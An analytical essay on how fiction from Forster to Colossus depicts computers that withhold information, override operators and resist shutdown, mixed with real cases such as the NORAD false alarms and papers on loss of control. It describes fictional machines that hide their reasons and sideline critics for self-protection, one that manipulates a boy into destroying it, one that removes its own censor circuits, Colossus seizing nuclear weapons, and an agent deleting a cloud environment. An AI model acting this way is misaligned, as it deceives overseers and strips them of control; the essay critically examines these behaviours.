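# How fiction depicts AI systems that control access to information and override human operators

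## How machines take control in these stories

Science fiction often depicts computers that control what people may know and override the people nominally in charge. The stories go back at least to E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a single machine keeps humanity alive underground. In later stories, machines control a spaceship, as HAL 9000 does in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), or nuclear missiles, as in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). New films on the theme came out in 2025 and 2026.

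The subject is narrower than the robot uprising. The word "robot" reached English through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which, as the political theorist Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, recounts, a newly invented class of artificial workers revolts against its human masters. Humanoid robots of that kind fall outside the subject unless they serve as the hands of something larger. What counts is a computing system that runs something, whether a ship, an arsenal, a city or an archive. (Forster's machine predates the electronic computer, but it does the same job.)

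### The terms

An *operator* is a person, such as a pilot, missile officer or technician, whose job is to direct or supervise a machine. The operator of a lift is the technician with the key to the control cabinet, not the passengers who press the buttons.

*Override* means that one party's command takes effect against another's, and either a human or a machine can do it. A pilot overrides the autopilot by switching it off and flying by hand. Many lifts override their passengers when a fire alarm sounds, returning to the ground floor whatever button has been pressed. Most people welcome both arrangements. *Lockout* is more severe, because the machine, or its design, stops authorised people from entering commands, reaching controls or switching it off. On a small scale, this happens to a bank clerk who mistypes her password three times and can't open a customer's file that she is authorised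 to see.

Two further terms concern knowledge. *Withholding* happens when the machine keeps information from people who need it, by its own choice or on someone's orders. A bank's fraud software may freeze an account and show the clerk only the word "declined", because the bank has decided not to show her the reason. *Opacity* means that people affected by a system cannot find out how or why it decides, because it is complex, secret or both. A customer whose loan application fails a computer's scoring test may find that nobody at the branch can explain the score. The difference matters for the remedy, because somebody could end the withholding by changing a setting, whereas a very complex scoring program may contain no explanation that a person could follow.

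An *essential system* is a service whose failure endangers many people, such as defence, power, life support, food supply or public records. An electricity grid is an essential system, but the lift in a small office is not. *Dependence* exists when a society or crew relies on a system so heavily that switching it off would be a disaster. A bank that keeps its accounts only in electronic form can turn off its computer, but its customers would then be unable to show what they own. *Irrevocable control* is authority that people give a machine with no built-in way to take it back. The time lock on a bank vault is a mild example, since it keeps everyone out, including the manager who set it, but only until morning. In fiction, the machine's control often has no time limit.

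Engineers classify some of these kinds of control in more detail. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) sets out a ten-level scale of automation, adapted from earlier work by Parasuraman and colleagues. At level one the computer gives no help. At level five it carries out its own suggestion only if a person approves, which is known as having a *human in the loop*. At level six a person has a limited time to veto the action. From level seven to level nine the computer acts by itself. It always informs people afterwards at level seven, only if they ask at level eight, and only if it decides to at level nine. At level ten it ignores people altogether.

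Much of the upper half of the scale therefore concerns information rather than action. Withholding and override belong in one subject because people cannot override a machine's action if they never learn of it. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) gives the example of a program that ranks patients in a crowded hospital and classes one of them as ineligible for emergency care. Under full automation, that patient gets no access. A nurse who oversees the program, knows the patient's history and has heard about the symptoms can judge the output wrong and override it. To do so, she needs both the authority and some knowledge that the program has not taken into account.

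### Four ways to lose control

People in these stories lose control because the machine refuses their orders, because it keeps them ignorant, because switching it off would do them too much harm, or because they gave up the ability to switch it off.

Refusal is the easiest way of taking control to recognise. The operator enters a command, and the machine does nothing or does something else. Refusal includes lockouts and any other case where a machine overrides a human. The machine doesn't have to decide to refuse, since the same scene results if a designer left out the manual control years earlier.

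People can lose control just as completely when they do not know what a machine is doing. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), compares this ignorance to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot stand because the body no longer reports its position. A working off switch is useless to someone who does not know when to press it. Wiener thought speed alone could cause this problem, because if a machine finishes its task before anyone understands what it is doing, criticism comes too late to matter. He also saw that automation tends to take away designers' and operators' understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions. As modest evidence, he cited checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training and play.

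A machine can take control without keeping a secret. The 2026 paper *The Chancellor Trap* argues that the danger in government lies less in a coup by conscious machines than in systems that influence which reports reach ministers, what context comes with them and how the first draft of a decision is worded. In this scenario, ministers keep their titles and still sign decisions, but they no longer make the judgements behind them.

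People who depend on a system may know exactly what is wrong and still do nothing. Winner described modern life as bound to systems of transport, communication, energy and food supply for which nobody has a ready alternative. He noted that people seldom think of these systems as a question of freedom, since they mostly do not restrain anyone. He took a small-scale example from Bruno Bettelheim, who ran an institution for psychotic children and tried to study each new convenience before adopting it. Bettelheim found that a device's advantages were always obvious, but its drawbacks often showed only after long use, when the staff relied on it too much to give it up over any single drawback. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that an organisation in finance, medicine or logistics can keep its legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, yet have no workable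 way to do without it. The paper's test is whether people could reverse the delegation in practice. It does not treat the trap as inevitable, since independent fallback systems, staff who still know the old methods and rehearsed procedures for changing over all make it easier to switch the system off.

Under irrevocable control, people cannot switch the machine off, whereas people who only depend on a machine still can, though with ruinous consequences. The machine may be doing exactly what its makers arranged. Wiener's warning applies most directly here. He said that if people start a machine whose action is too "fast and irrevocable" for them to interfere, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should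 have stopped production six months earlier. That owner could have stopped the factory but didn't know in time that he should. Under irrevocable control, he couldn't have stopped it even if he had known.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can lose control without a machine gaining it. The paper defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly reach and then to reach them reliably, so disruption is enough to take control away. One of its examples comes from December 2025, when an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote a whole computing environment at Amazon's cloud business and caused an outage of more than 13 hours. During the outage, people who relied on the service could not do what they had set out to do, even though the agent did not rule anybody.

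Chin and colleagues' account of what control requires also fits the four ways fairly well. A controller has to keep sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and has to be able to change goals along the way. Ignorance prevents sensing, refusal prevents intervention, and giving away the switch removes the power to change goals. Dependence fits more loosely, perhaps as a lack of what they call "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever happens in the environment. Their definition is too broad to distinguish between many novels, since it counts people who miss trains as having lost some control. But it does include stories in which the machine breaks down and people find that they can no longer live without it.

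### Four questions to ask of every work

Stories from different decades are hard to compare by plot, so it is easier to ask the same questions about each one: what the system runs, what people cannot learn or do, who decided that, and how people regain control, if they do.

A real case shows how the questions work. *The Chancellor Trap* discusses an automated system that raised debts against people on welfare. It ran debt recovery, which for the people concerned was close to an essential system. Recipients could not in practice contest a notice, because the system presumed its own figures correct and left them to prove otherwise. Ministers, for their part, did not learn how much harm the policy was doing. No machine chose any of this; officials had set up a process with that presumption in it. Control came back from outside, when the scale of the injustice forced a Royal Commission, a formal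 public inquiry. (The paper adds that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints long before. That may be right, but manual bureaucracies have also ignored a great many complaints.)

Of the four questions, "Who decided that?" is usually the hardest to answer. A computer may keep a secret for its own reasons or because its owners told it to, and who is to blame depends on which. Sometimes nobody chose the outcome. Wiener pointed to older stories about magic that carries out instructions literally, among them W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and soon afterwards receives that sum from his son's employer as compensation for the son's death in the factory's machinery. Many fictional computers also carry out instructions literally, and it would be a mistake to describe them as rebels.

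Whether people can regain control depends largely on what they have lost. Chin and colleagues note that control often returns once somebody fixes the underlying fault, as when a truck driver skids on a wet road, recovers and still arrives. They also distinguish between levels of control, using the *Titanic* as an example. The ship could have survived the loss of four watertight compartments, but the iceberg opened five, so the crew could not save it. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have reached New York, though late. Characters in fiction may likewise survive the loss of their ship, or survive but remain under the machine's control.

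### Why fiction is indirect evidence

A century of such stories offers some evidence of what the public feared, because writers who want an audience have reason to choose dangers it will recognise. But the inference has several weaknesses.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) suggested in *Existential Risks* that if people's sense of which futures are realistic comes from films, television and novels, they will overrate the futures that make good stories. He called this "good-story bias" but did not test it. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successors. That might be more likely than a heroic victory over robot warriors, but it would be no fun to watch. The bias seems especially relevant to computers. A plot needs conflict, and a computer that locks a door and speaks calmly provides it more easily than twenty years of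 growing reliance on a payments system. If famous works contain more lockouts than slow dependence, the reason may be that lockouts are easier to write into a screenplay, so the difference would not show that people worry less about dependence.

Bostrom's argument also raises doubt about whether stories create public fears or reflect them. They may do both, so even a close match between films and public surveys would not show whether the stories or the fears came first.

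A novel usually has one author, and only a handful of people have a real say in the plot of a film. Their worries may be their own or may come from earlier fiction. After 1968, anyone who wrote a soft-spoken ship's computer was influenced by HAL, whatever the public thought about computers that year.

The few works that readers and critics remember are also not a fair sample. Even a generous canon of two hundred nineteenth-century British novels would be less than one per cent of the novels published in Britain that century. Without a count of the forgotten works, there is no reason to expect the remembered fiction about computers to be more representative.

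A story's literal danger may stand for another one. Winner read the revolt in *R.U.R.* as a metaphor for a subtler loss of mastery, in which people come to depend on creations they no longer understand. If he was right, readers misidentify the fear when they take the play as evidence that audiences in the 1920s expected an armed revolt by artificial workers.

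## 1909 to 1958: machines that society cannot switch off

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), published eleven years before *R.U.R.*, deals with dependence on machines directly, without using a revolt as a symbol for it. Nobody in the story fights the Machine for control or tries to turn it off. It wears out, and the people who depend on it die. Murray Leinster and Isaac Asimov later wrote about the same problem with computers. In their stories, someone considers switching the computer off, but there is always a reason not to.

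### Forster: nobody left to repair the Machine

Forster's characters live underground, each in an identical room. Vashti, who lectures on music, presses buttons for food, clothes, a hot bath or literature, and the Machine makes the air she breathes. She also has nearly all her contact with other people through the Machine. She knows several thousand people, mostly as images on a glowing plate, and her audience listens to her lectures from their armchairs. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the earth, wants her to visit him because the plate shows him only "something like you", but Vashti thinks the likeness is good enough.

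At the start of the story, anyone can legally visit the surface by applying for an Egression-permit and calling for a respirator, and a lecturer on the sea has recently done so. Kuno climbs out through an old ventilation shaft without a permit. The Central Committee, which administers the Machine, threatens him with "Homelessness", meaning expulsion to the surface, whose air everyone believes is fatal. Later the Committee abolishes respirators, and few people mind. Lecturers on the sea find that they can compile a new lecture out of old ones, and one celebrated speaker tells his audience, "Beware of first-hand ideas!" He explains that anyone curious about the French Revolution should learn what one commentator thought another commentator thought, and so on through a chain of ten.

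Forster is joking, but the plot depends on this taste for hearsay, because the belief that keeps everyone inside is itself hearsay. Kuno says that he met a woman on the surface, and at the end he says that people are hiding there in the mist and the ferns. Vashti objects that no air-ship has detected them and no lecturer has discussed them, but air-ship passengers keep the blinds down and lecturers copy from one another. The reader has only Kuno's word too, and he bled from the nose and ears when he first came out, so the surface might well kill most people who had grown up on the Machine's air. Once the respirators have gone, nobody can find out. People have thrown away the means of checking, which is not quite the same as an official withholding the facts.

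They have lost the ability to repair the Machine in much the same way. Its designers left full directions, but each of their successors learned only one portion, until "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". An automatic Mending Apparatus does the maintenance, and for a long time it works well. When Kuno's exit lets air escape, the apparatus closes the gap and sends out long white appendages, which he takes for worms, to drag him back underground. Kuno believes that they hunted him, but they also collected brushwood and bundles of fern, which looks more like tidying up than pursuit. He says, however, that one of them killed the woman when she came to help.

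Then the Mending Apparatus begins to fail. Vashti hears gasping noises in her symphonies and complains to the repairs committee, which promises to fix them "shortly". She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that it takes complaints only through the committee she is complaining about. When she asks whether others have complained, the committee refuses to answer. This refusal may do real harm, because a count of complaints might have shown people how far the trouble had spread. Instead they get used to each defect, from mouldy fruit to stinking bathwater, until one day, all over the world, the beds fail to appear. Only then does the committee admit that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and by then nobody knows how to do it. The communication system breaks down without warning, and then the light and air fail too. Vashti's door still opens because it works on a simple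 hinge and, unlike almost everything else in her life, does not depend on the central power station in France.

Kuno blames the Machine, which he thinks would let people die if it could run without them. The narrator blames neither the Machine nor the Central Committee, which in his view announced changes it did not cause. The narrator's account fits the events better. The people who talk about what the Machine "wishes" are mainly its worshippers, and their reverence makes complaining feel impious.

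Forster built the Machine from equipment that his readers knew: telephones, speaking-tubes, pneumatic post and a power station. Vashti has a switch for isolating herself, and the calls that burst in when she turns it off resemble those of a telephone exchange rather than a computer. In a preface quoted in NYU's *The Machine Stops*, a medical-humanities guide to the story, Forster called it "a counterblast to one of the heavens of H.G.Wells". Classics of Science Fiction's *When Did E. M. Forster's The Machine Stops Become Science Fiction* (2020) identifies that heaven as *A Modern Utopia*, serialised in 1904 and 1905. Forster also had a more private motive, the fear that machines would crush "such a soul as mine", according to the physicist Sidney Perkowitz, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *A great author foresaw our discontent with the 'Internet of Things'* (2015). The story was one novelist's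 quarrel with another, printed in the *Oxford and Cambridge Review*, so it doesn't reveal much about what the British public feared in 1909.

Claims that Forster had predicted the future in "The Machine Stops" came much later. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, the academic K. W. Gransden found it the "most tedious" of Forster's stories in 1962. In 2020 the BBC's Will Gompertz called it an astonishingly accurate description of life in lockdown, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet, thought it sounded like everybody on Zoom. The Los Angeles Times had already compared it to internet-connected household devices, and UnHerd has since compared the Machine's recycled culture with chatbots. Because the story fits all of these, it is probably describing dependence in general, and nobody could have used it to forecast any one of them.

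### Leinster: a machine that answers everyone

In Forster's world people stop wanting to know things. Leinster (1946) imagined the opposite problem in *A Logic Named Joe*, where everyone can find out anything. Each home has a "logic", which looks like a television with keys. It connects to "the tank", a building full of recorded facts and relays (electrically operated switches that route each request). People use their logics to telephone, watch programmes, check the weather and do their accounts. Censor circuits block some questions, and the screen then reads "Public Policy Forbids This Service".

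A deviation on the assembly line, too small for precision gauges to measure, gives one logic ambitions of his own. The narrator later names him Joe. Joe passes the factory's tests and goes on a Saturday night to the Korlanovitch family, who drive off on Sunday and leave him turned on. By about two that afternoon he has apparently explored the tank, worked out that logics could do far more for people than anyone asks of them, and rearranged the relays so that they will. He has also blocked the censor circuits. Screens everywhere now display a message inviting users to ask how to do whatever they want.

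A maintenance man jokingly asks how to get rid of his wife. The logic asks whether she is blonde or brunette, then names a poison that kills only blondes and assures him that no court could convict him. A drunk learns how to sober up in five minutes and makes a fortune from the recipe. A fourteen-year-old boy gets plans for a counterfeiting machine. Over the following day, the town has fifty-four more robberies than normal, all of them well planned. As the narrator sees it, Joe means no harm and just wants to work properly.

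The family comes home at seven and turns Joe off, and the new service stops at once, though nobody knows why. On Monday the children turn him on again. A woman named Laurine asks her logic to find an old boyfriend, the narrator, whom she knows as Ducky. His home logic is unlisted, so the tank has no record of where to find him. To find him, Joe makes logics ask people their names when they try to place a call. As a free demonstration, the screen then gives the tank's information about the person, including charge accounts, arrests and marital separations. Anyone can enter a neighbour's name and read the same details about them.

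By now the tank's technicians have cut off the records on high explosives. They are still trying to block records on murder and stop circuits from moving money between banks. The narrator tells one of them to shut down the tank. He answers that it has done the computing for every business office for years, distributes 94 per cent of all broadcast programmes, carries every personal call and holds the record of every business agreement. Without it, he says, people would return to "a kind of civilization we have forgotten how to run".

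The technician knows what the tank is doing and never suggests that the switch is out of reach, but he refuses to shut it down because society depends on it and the alternative is worse. The narrator accepts this argument, listing what the logics replaced, from typewriters and reference libraries to messengers and filing clerks, and concluding that everything would collapse without them. Neither man's reasoning is obviously wrong, but both consider only whether to shut down the tank because they assume that the fault lies there. The narrator eventually realises that only a logic can make the relays close, so some individual logic must be responsible. He asks a coin-operated logic in a restaurant whether a logic could be modified to plan beyond human capacities, how large the change would be, and where to find such a machine. It gives him the Korlanovitch address, and he drives there and swaps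 Joe for a spare.

Logics cannot give false answers, and Joe has removed the blocks on what people may ask, so the same openness that caused the damage makes the repair possible. Joe would have been much harder to find if it had withheld information.

Leinster's story also defends withholding some information. The censor circuits keep information back on somebody's orders, and order breaks down without them. But the narrator finds it hard to say what should be withheld, because working out how to poison a wife differs only in degree from working out a cube root. The same service gives an industrial researcher an answer that his colleagues had sought for thirty years. It also tells a retired preacher, who asks how to cure the human race of lust, how to build a transmitter that would do it, though he lacks the funds. His case is more worrying than the poisoner's, which endangers one woman,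 because the transmitter would have changed everyone without their consent.

The narrator, a maintenance man, keeps Joe in his cellar and has told his employer that the machine is smashed. He sometimes thinks of plugging it in to get rich or to learn how to avoid growing old, and civilisation is safe only as long as he doesn't.

Leinster, whose real name was Will F. Jenkins, published the story in the March 1946 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, then the leading magazine in the field. The US Army had shown ENIAC, its electronic calculator, to the press only that February, so press reports of it can hardly have been his model. The Computer History Museum thinks he had little first-hand knowledge of computing, though he may have read press reports on the work of the engineer Vannevar Bush. The tank is best understood as a telephone exchange with a library attached, and the museum points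 out that relays were used in telephone equipment as well as in early computers.

NBC broadcast a version of the story in its radio series *Dimension X*, on July 1, 1950, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *A Logic Named Joe*. Eric Swedin and David Ferro published a scholarly essay about it, *Murray Leinster and "A Logic Named Joe"*, in 2011. By then the internet had changed what readers noticed in the story, as the title of Gizmodo's *The 1946 Story That Predicted How Crazy the Internet Could Get* shows. The museum ranks it among the most prescient works of science fiction but also describes how it differs from the internet. The early internet had no central machine to which every other computer connected, whereas Leinster's technician faces his dilemma because so much runs through the tank. The characters also assume that computing machines cannot make mistakes, so no one doubts a logic's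 answers. The museum concedes that direct effects of science fiction on technology are hard to find, and it names no engineer who built anything because of the story.

### Asimov: machines that hide their reasons

"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), involves neither a breakdown nor a manufacturing fault. It is set in 2052, when four giant computers called the Machines, one for each region of the world, direct the economy. They count as robots, so they must obey Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. War, famine and unemployment have ended.

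Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed some small errors. World Steel has produced 20,000 long tons too much. The Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are falling short, and a food plant at Tientsin has laid men off. Waste in the Eastern Region's food industry has risen about a hundredfold, from about a thousandth of one per cent of turnover to nearly a tenth of one per cent. It looks to Byerley as if the Machines are "starting to glitch", in the words of Deseret News' *Isaac Asimov on AI and robots* (2026). He takes the problem to Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, and they work through the possible causes.

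The first explanation considered is a faulty Machine. Vincent Silver, director of research at the firm that builds the Machines, says that they correct themselves and cannot be in error, and that no human could check them. Mathematicians designed one artificial brain, used it to calculate a more complicated one, and so on for ten steps until they reached the Machines. Byerley and Silver therefore gave a Machine the steel data, its own earlier answer and what had happened since, and asked it to explain the discrepancy. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

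The official who runs the Northern Region explains that it is hard to get false answers from a Machine by giving it false data, because it compares each new figure with the data it already has. If told that Iowa's average July temperature is 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it would give no answer. To deceive it, somebody would have to invent a whole set of consistent false data, which he thinks is almost beyond human ability.

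Byerley concludes that people must be getting correct answers and ignoring them. He suspects the Society for Humanity, an association of powerful men who dislike taking orders from computers. Its members include five directors of World Steel; Villafranca, the canal's engineer; Vrasayana, the head of a failed iodine plant; and at least one of the men behind the company that ran the mercury mines. Byerley plans to outlaw the Society and make applicants for executive and technical posts swear that they are not members.

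Calvin tells him that this will fail because a Machine treats disobedience as more data. If a manager always makes a tenth more steel than instructed, for example, the Machine can ask him for less and get the amount it wanted. Since nobody can cause a lasting error by ignoring the Machines, the Machines must want any errors that persist. She argues that because they serve all humanity, their First Law has become a duty to protect humanity as a whole. Economic dislocation is the greatest harm, and destroying the Machines would be its most likely cause, so they must first protect themselves. She concludes that they have arranged small failures to remove their opponents from influential jobs. She now understands the Machine's odd reply. An explanation exists, but the Machine will not admit to it because people would be unhappy to learn that they no longer direct their own future.

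Calvin calls her inference a guess based on a lifetime's experience of robots. Villafranca's insistence that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time supports her theory over Byerley's, which implies that he was lying. Her theory also explains why the Machine failed to warn Vrasayana that a more efficient competitor was about to open in his city. But the story doesn't connect any member of the Society with the layoffs at Tientsin, one of the errors that started the inquiry. And once a person believes that the Machines arrange failures for good reasons, almost any failure, even a real one, will seem to confirm that belief.

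Officially the Machines only give advice, which people are free to reject, so they would sit low on the ten-level scale of automation. If Calvin is right, they belong near the top, at level nine, where a computer acts on its own and tells people only if it decides to. They can override people without locking them out. The official in charge of the Eastern Region cheerfully calls his job largely a sinecure, much like the hollowed-out government that *The Chancellor Trap* describes.

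Calvin makes a serious case for this arrangement. It has abolished war and hunger, and its victims suffer little. Vrasayana, for instance, loses his plant but becomes an engineer in the new one. When Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its future, she answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces that it didn't understand. She says the Machines do understand these forces, and she considers their secrecy kind because the truth would hurt people.

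The comparison with the climate is the weakest part of this argument. A drought ruins people regardless of their opinions, but the Machines pick out their critics and remove them from positions of influence. These critics are the people most likely to notice if a Machine went wrong, and the secrecy keeps everyone else from looking. The wider duty to humanity is also troubling, because nobody in the story authorises it and it permits harm to individuals that the original First Law forbids.

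There is also a question of competence, which Asimov raises and then drops. The Northern official mentions that the Machines cannot yet replace the men who grade cotton by pulling at a tuft and feeling it, because the graders can't explain what they are judging and so nobody can turn it into data. Yet Calvin trusts the Machines to know whether humanity would be happiest in cities, in a pastoral society, under a caste system or in anarchy. That must be harder to put into figures than the feel of cotton. The argument comes down to her premise that the Machines cannot be wrong, and the man who vouches for it admits that he can't check. (Calvin also believes that Byerley is secretly a robot, in which case no human official has heard the explanation at all.)

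The story draws on economic planning as much as computing. When Asimov wrote it, economists had been arguing for decades over whether a central planner could gather enough information to run an economy, and the cotton graders are a good example for the sceptics. Byerley says that the arrival of robots and interplanetary travel made it seem less important "whether the world was Adam Smith or Karl Marx". The Machines came later, to keep the new robot economy stable, and in his view it then no longer mattered who owned a factory, since any owner could use it only as the Machines directed.

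Asimov later had a character argue against such help. In "The Life and Times of Multivac", reprinted in Creative Computing (1976), a woman who wants to do without the ruling computer warns, "Further help will soften us to death." Tell Tale Books' *The Life and Times of Multivac* dates the story to January 1975. The 1950 story has had less success as drama. Asimov Reviews acknowledges its "golden picture" of a world under robot law but finds it weak because nothing much happens in it. This verdict is roughly what Bostrom's good-story bias would lead one to expect.

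### Multivac's plan

Asimov had already used Multivac in *All the Troubles of the World*, which Inventaire dates to April 1958. The name echoes UNIVAC, an American commercial computer of the early 1950s. Multivac manages the economy, holds information on everybody and forecasts crimes so that officials can prevent them. When it warns of a serious crime connected with a man called Joseph Manners, officials put him under house arrest without telling him what he is expected to do, and the forecast gets worse.

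The officials have confined the wrong person. Multivac's records treat children as part of their parents' households, and the danger comes from Manners's teenage son, Ben. At a public terminal, Ben asks Multivac how to help his father, and it gives him detailed instructions that would wreck Multivac itself if he carried them out. The officials stop him just in time, and one of them works out that Multivac planned the whole sequence, including the arrest that gave the boy his motive. Multivac has carried everyone's troubles for years, and when the official asks what it wants most, it answers that it wants to die.

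Like the Machines, Multivac answers people's questions so that they do what it wants, and it hides its purpose. The Machines do this to survive and Multivac does it to be destroyed, but Ben could not have told from his instructions which kind of computer he was dealing with. The officials learn what Multivac wants only because one of them thinks to ask. Asimov ends the story with the computer's answer, which leaves the officials in charge of a machine that wants them to turn it off and a world that cannot manage without it.

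## 1954 to 1991: computers in command of weapons

In 1958, the US Air Force declared the first site of the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a computer network for air defence, operational, according to Ed Thelen's *IBM SAGE*. SAGE tracked aircraft and guided fighters towards Soviet bombers, but a person still decided whether to shoot. In the fiction of the next three decades, characters usually give that decision to the computer or set up a procedure that no one can stop in time.

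### SAGE and the NORAD false alarms

After Americans learned in September 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, the Air Force asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for help with air defence, which led to the founding of MIT Lincoln Laboratory. According to the laboratory's history, the physicist George Valley visited a radar station and found wartime equipment and operators with minimal training. His committee calculated that a bomber could evade radar by flying low for only a tenth of its journey. The remedy was to place many radars close together and have one computer combine their signals in real time. Manufacturers thought Valley was a crackpot, because no computer then on sale was fast enough. He found one at MIT called Whirlwind, which its sponsor was about to abandon. In September 1950 a radar sent its signal from a passing aircraft over a telephone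 line to Whirlwind, which displayed the result on its monitor.

SAGE eventually linked 23 sites in the United States and Canada, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. Operators used a light gun to pick out an aircraft on the screen and give it an identification number. An account that Pocket republished describes a fighter flying on autopilot using data from the ground. Once the target was within range of his own radar, the pilot took control, chose a weapon and fired. The autopilot then flew him home. By 1963, when the whole network was working, the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles, which left people much less time to think.

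NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command headquartered inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, was responsible for warning of missile attacks. On 9 November 1979 its computers reported a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning saying that 250 missiles were on their way, then another saying that there were 2,200. A minute before he meant to ring Carter, he heard in a third call that the other warning systems had detected nothing. This version comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes it. Another National Security Archive release gives the number of missiles on the screens as 1,400, so the figures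 in the anecdote may have grown.

The false alarm began while NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. The US General Accounting Office's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) also concluded that test data had entered the live system, though NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. People caught the error by checking instruments that the test had not affected. Radar stations reported no missiles, and after six minutes without confirmation from the satellites, American leaders decided against retaliation, according to the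 Union of Concerned Scientists.

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), traced the alarms of June 1980 to a more ordinary cause, a faulty circuit that cost 46 cents. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a filler message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the faulty circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

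At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch and could not see what data their own equipment was sending to others. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. Within minutes, staff at all the command posts decided that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warning recurred. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, notes that some bomber crews had started their engines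 again.

NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer looked like a warning, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending out. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The remedy for the November problem was a separate test centre, which cost $16 million.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that Americans depended on these computers but that "we are not controlled by them", and they denied that the country had been close to nuclear war. GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions can be right, because starting a bomber's engines falls far short of sending it to attack Russia. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have been threats, and none reached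 the stage that involves the president. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thought officials took too much comfort from this record. The people watching the screens might have been more nervous if the same false alarm had come during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Hart and Goldwater also worried that staff might not recognise a real attack if nonsense data came just before it.

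NORAD staff had a second source of information, a few minutes to consult it, and the authority to do nothing. Characters in the stories tend to lack at least one of these.

### How Colossus takes control

The British writer D. F. Jones published the novel *Colossus* in 1966, and Joseph Sargent directed the film adaptation, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in 1970. In both, the American government gives a computer command of its nuclear weapons, and the computer uses them to rule the world. In the film, this happens in stages, and people make the worst mistakes before the computer has done anything wrong.

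At the start of the film, Dr Charles Forbin walks alone through Colossus, an enormous computer inside a mountain, and switches it on. He then leaves, withdraws the bridge behind him and turns on a barrier of lethal radiation. Colossus has its own nuclear reactor, so nobody can cut its power. Forbin presents this isolation to reporters as an advantage, telling them that "there's no way in; no human being can touch it", as quoted by the film review site Horror Guys. He also says that the machine is incapable of independent thought. His staff can still type questions and instructions to it, but they cannot make it obey.

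The President then announces that Colossus has been responsible for the nation's defence since three o'clock that morning. It will decide from its own data whether an attack is coming and launch whatever weapons it thinks appropriate. Sci-fi interfaces' *Overview — Colossus* (2019) transcribes his speech, including the assurance that "It cannot act at all so long as there is no threat." He doesn't say who decides what counts as a threat, but by his own account of the system, Colossus does.

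Almost at once Colossus reports that "there is another system", a Soviet counterpart called Guardian, unknown to the Americans. It demands a link to Guardian, and the governments agree, partly to find out what the other side's machine can do. The two computers start with multiplication tables and reach calculus in less than an hour. Forbin's staff find new physics in the printouts. Then the machines switch to their own language, and nobody can tell whether they are discussing gravitation or military secrets.

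The two leaders therefore cut the link. Both machines demand that it be restored and threaten action. When the humans ignore them, Colossus fires a missile at a Soviet oil complex and Guardian fires one at Texas. The Americans reconnect their side in time for Colossus to destroy the incoming missile. The Soviets say they are trying to reconnect theirs, but they are too late, and the other missile destroys the complex and a nearby town. The Soviet government blames a meteorite. In the novel, both machines intercept the missiles once the leaders give in, but the explosions still kill thousands.

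Forbin flies to Rome to meet Dr Kuprin, who designed Guardian, before the machines can watch them everywhere. Soviet agents acting on the machines' orders shoot Kuprin in front of him. Colossus explains that Kuprin was redundant because Forbin was available. It then has cameras installed throughout Forbin's quarters, sets his hours, diet and exercise, and corrects how he mixes a martini.

Forbin gains one gap in Colossus's surveillance by claiming that his colleague Dr Cleo Markham is his mistress and that they need privacy. Colossus asks how many nights a week he requires a woman. When he says every night, it replies that it asked what he requires, not what he wants, and they settle on four. The couple must undress in front of the cameras to prove that they are not carrying messages. Colossus then switches off the bedroom camera, as promised, and Markham tells Forbin what the others are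 planning.

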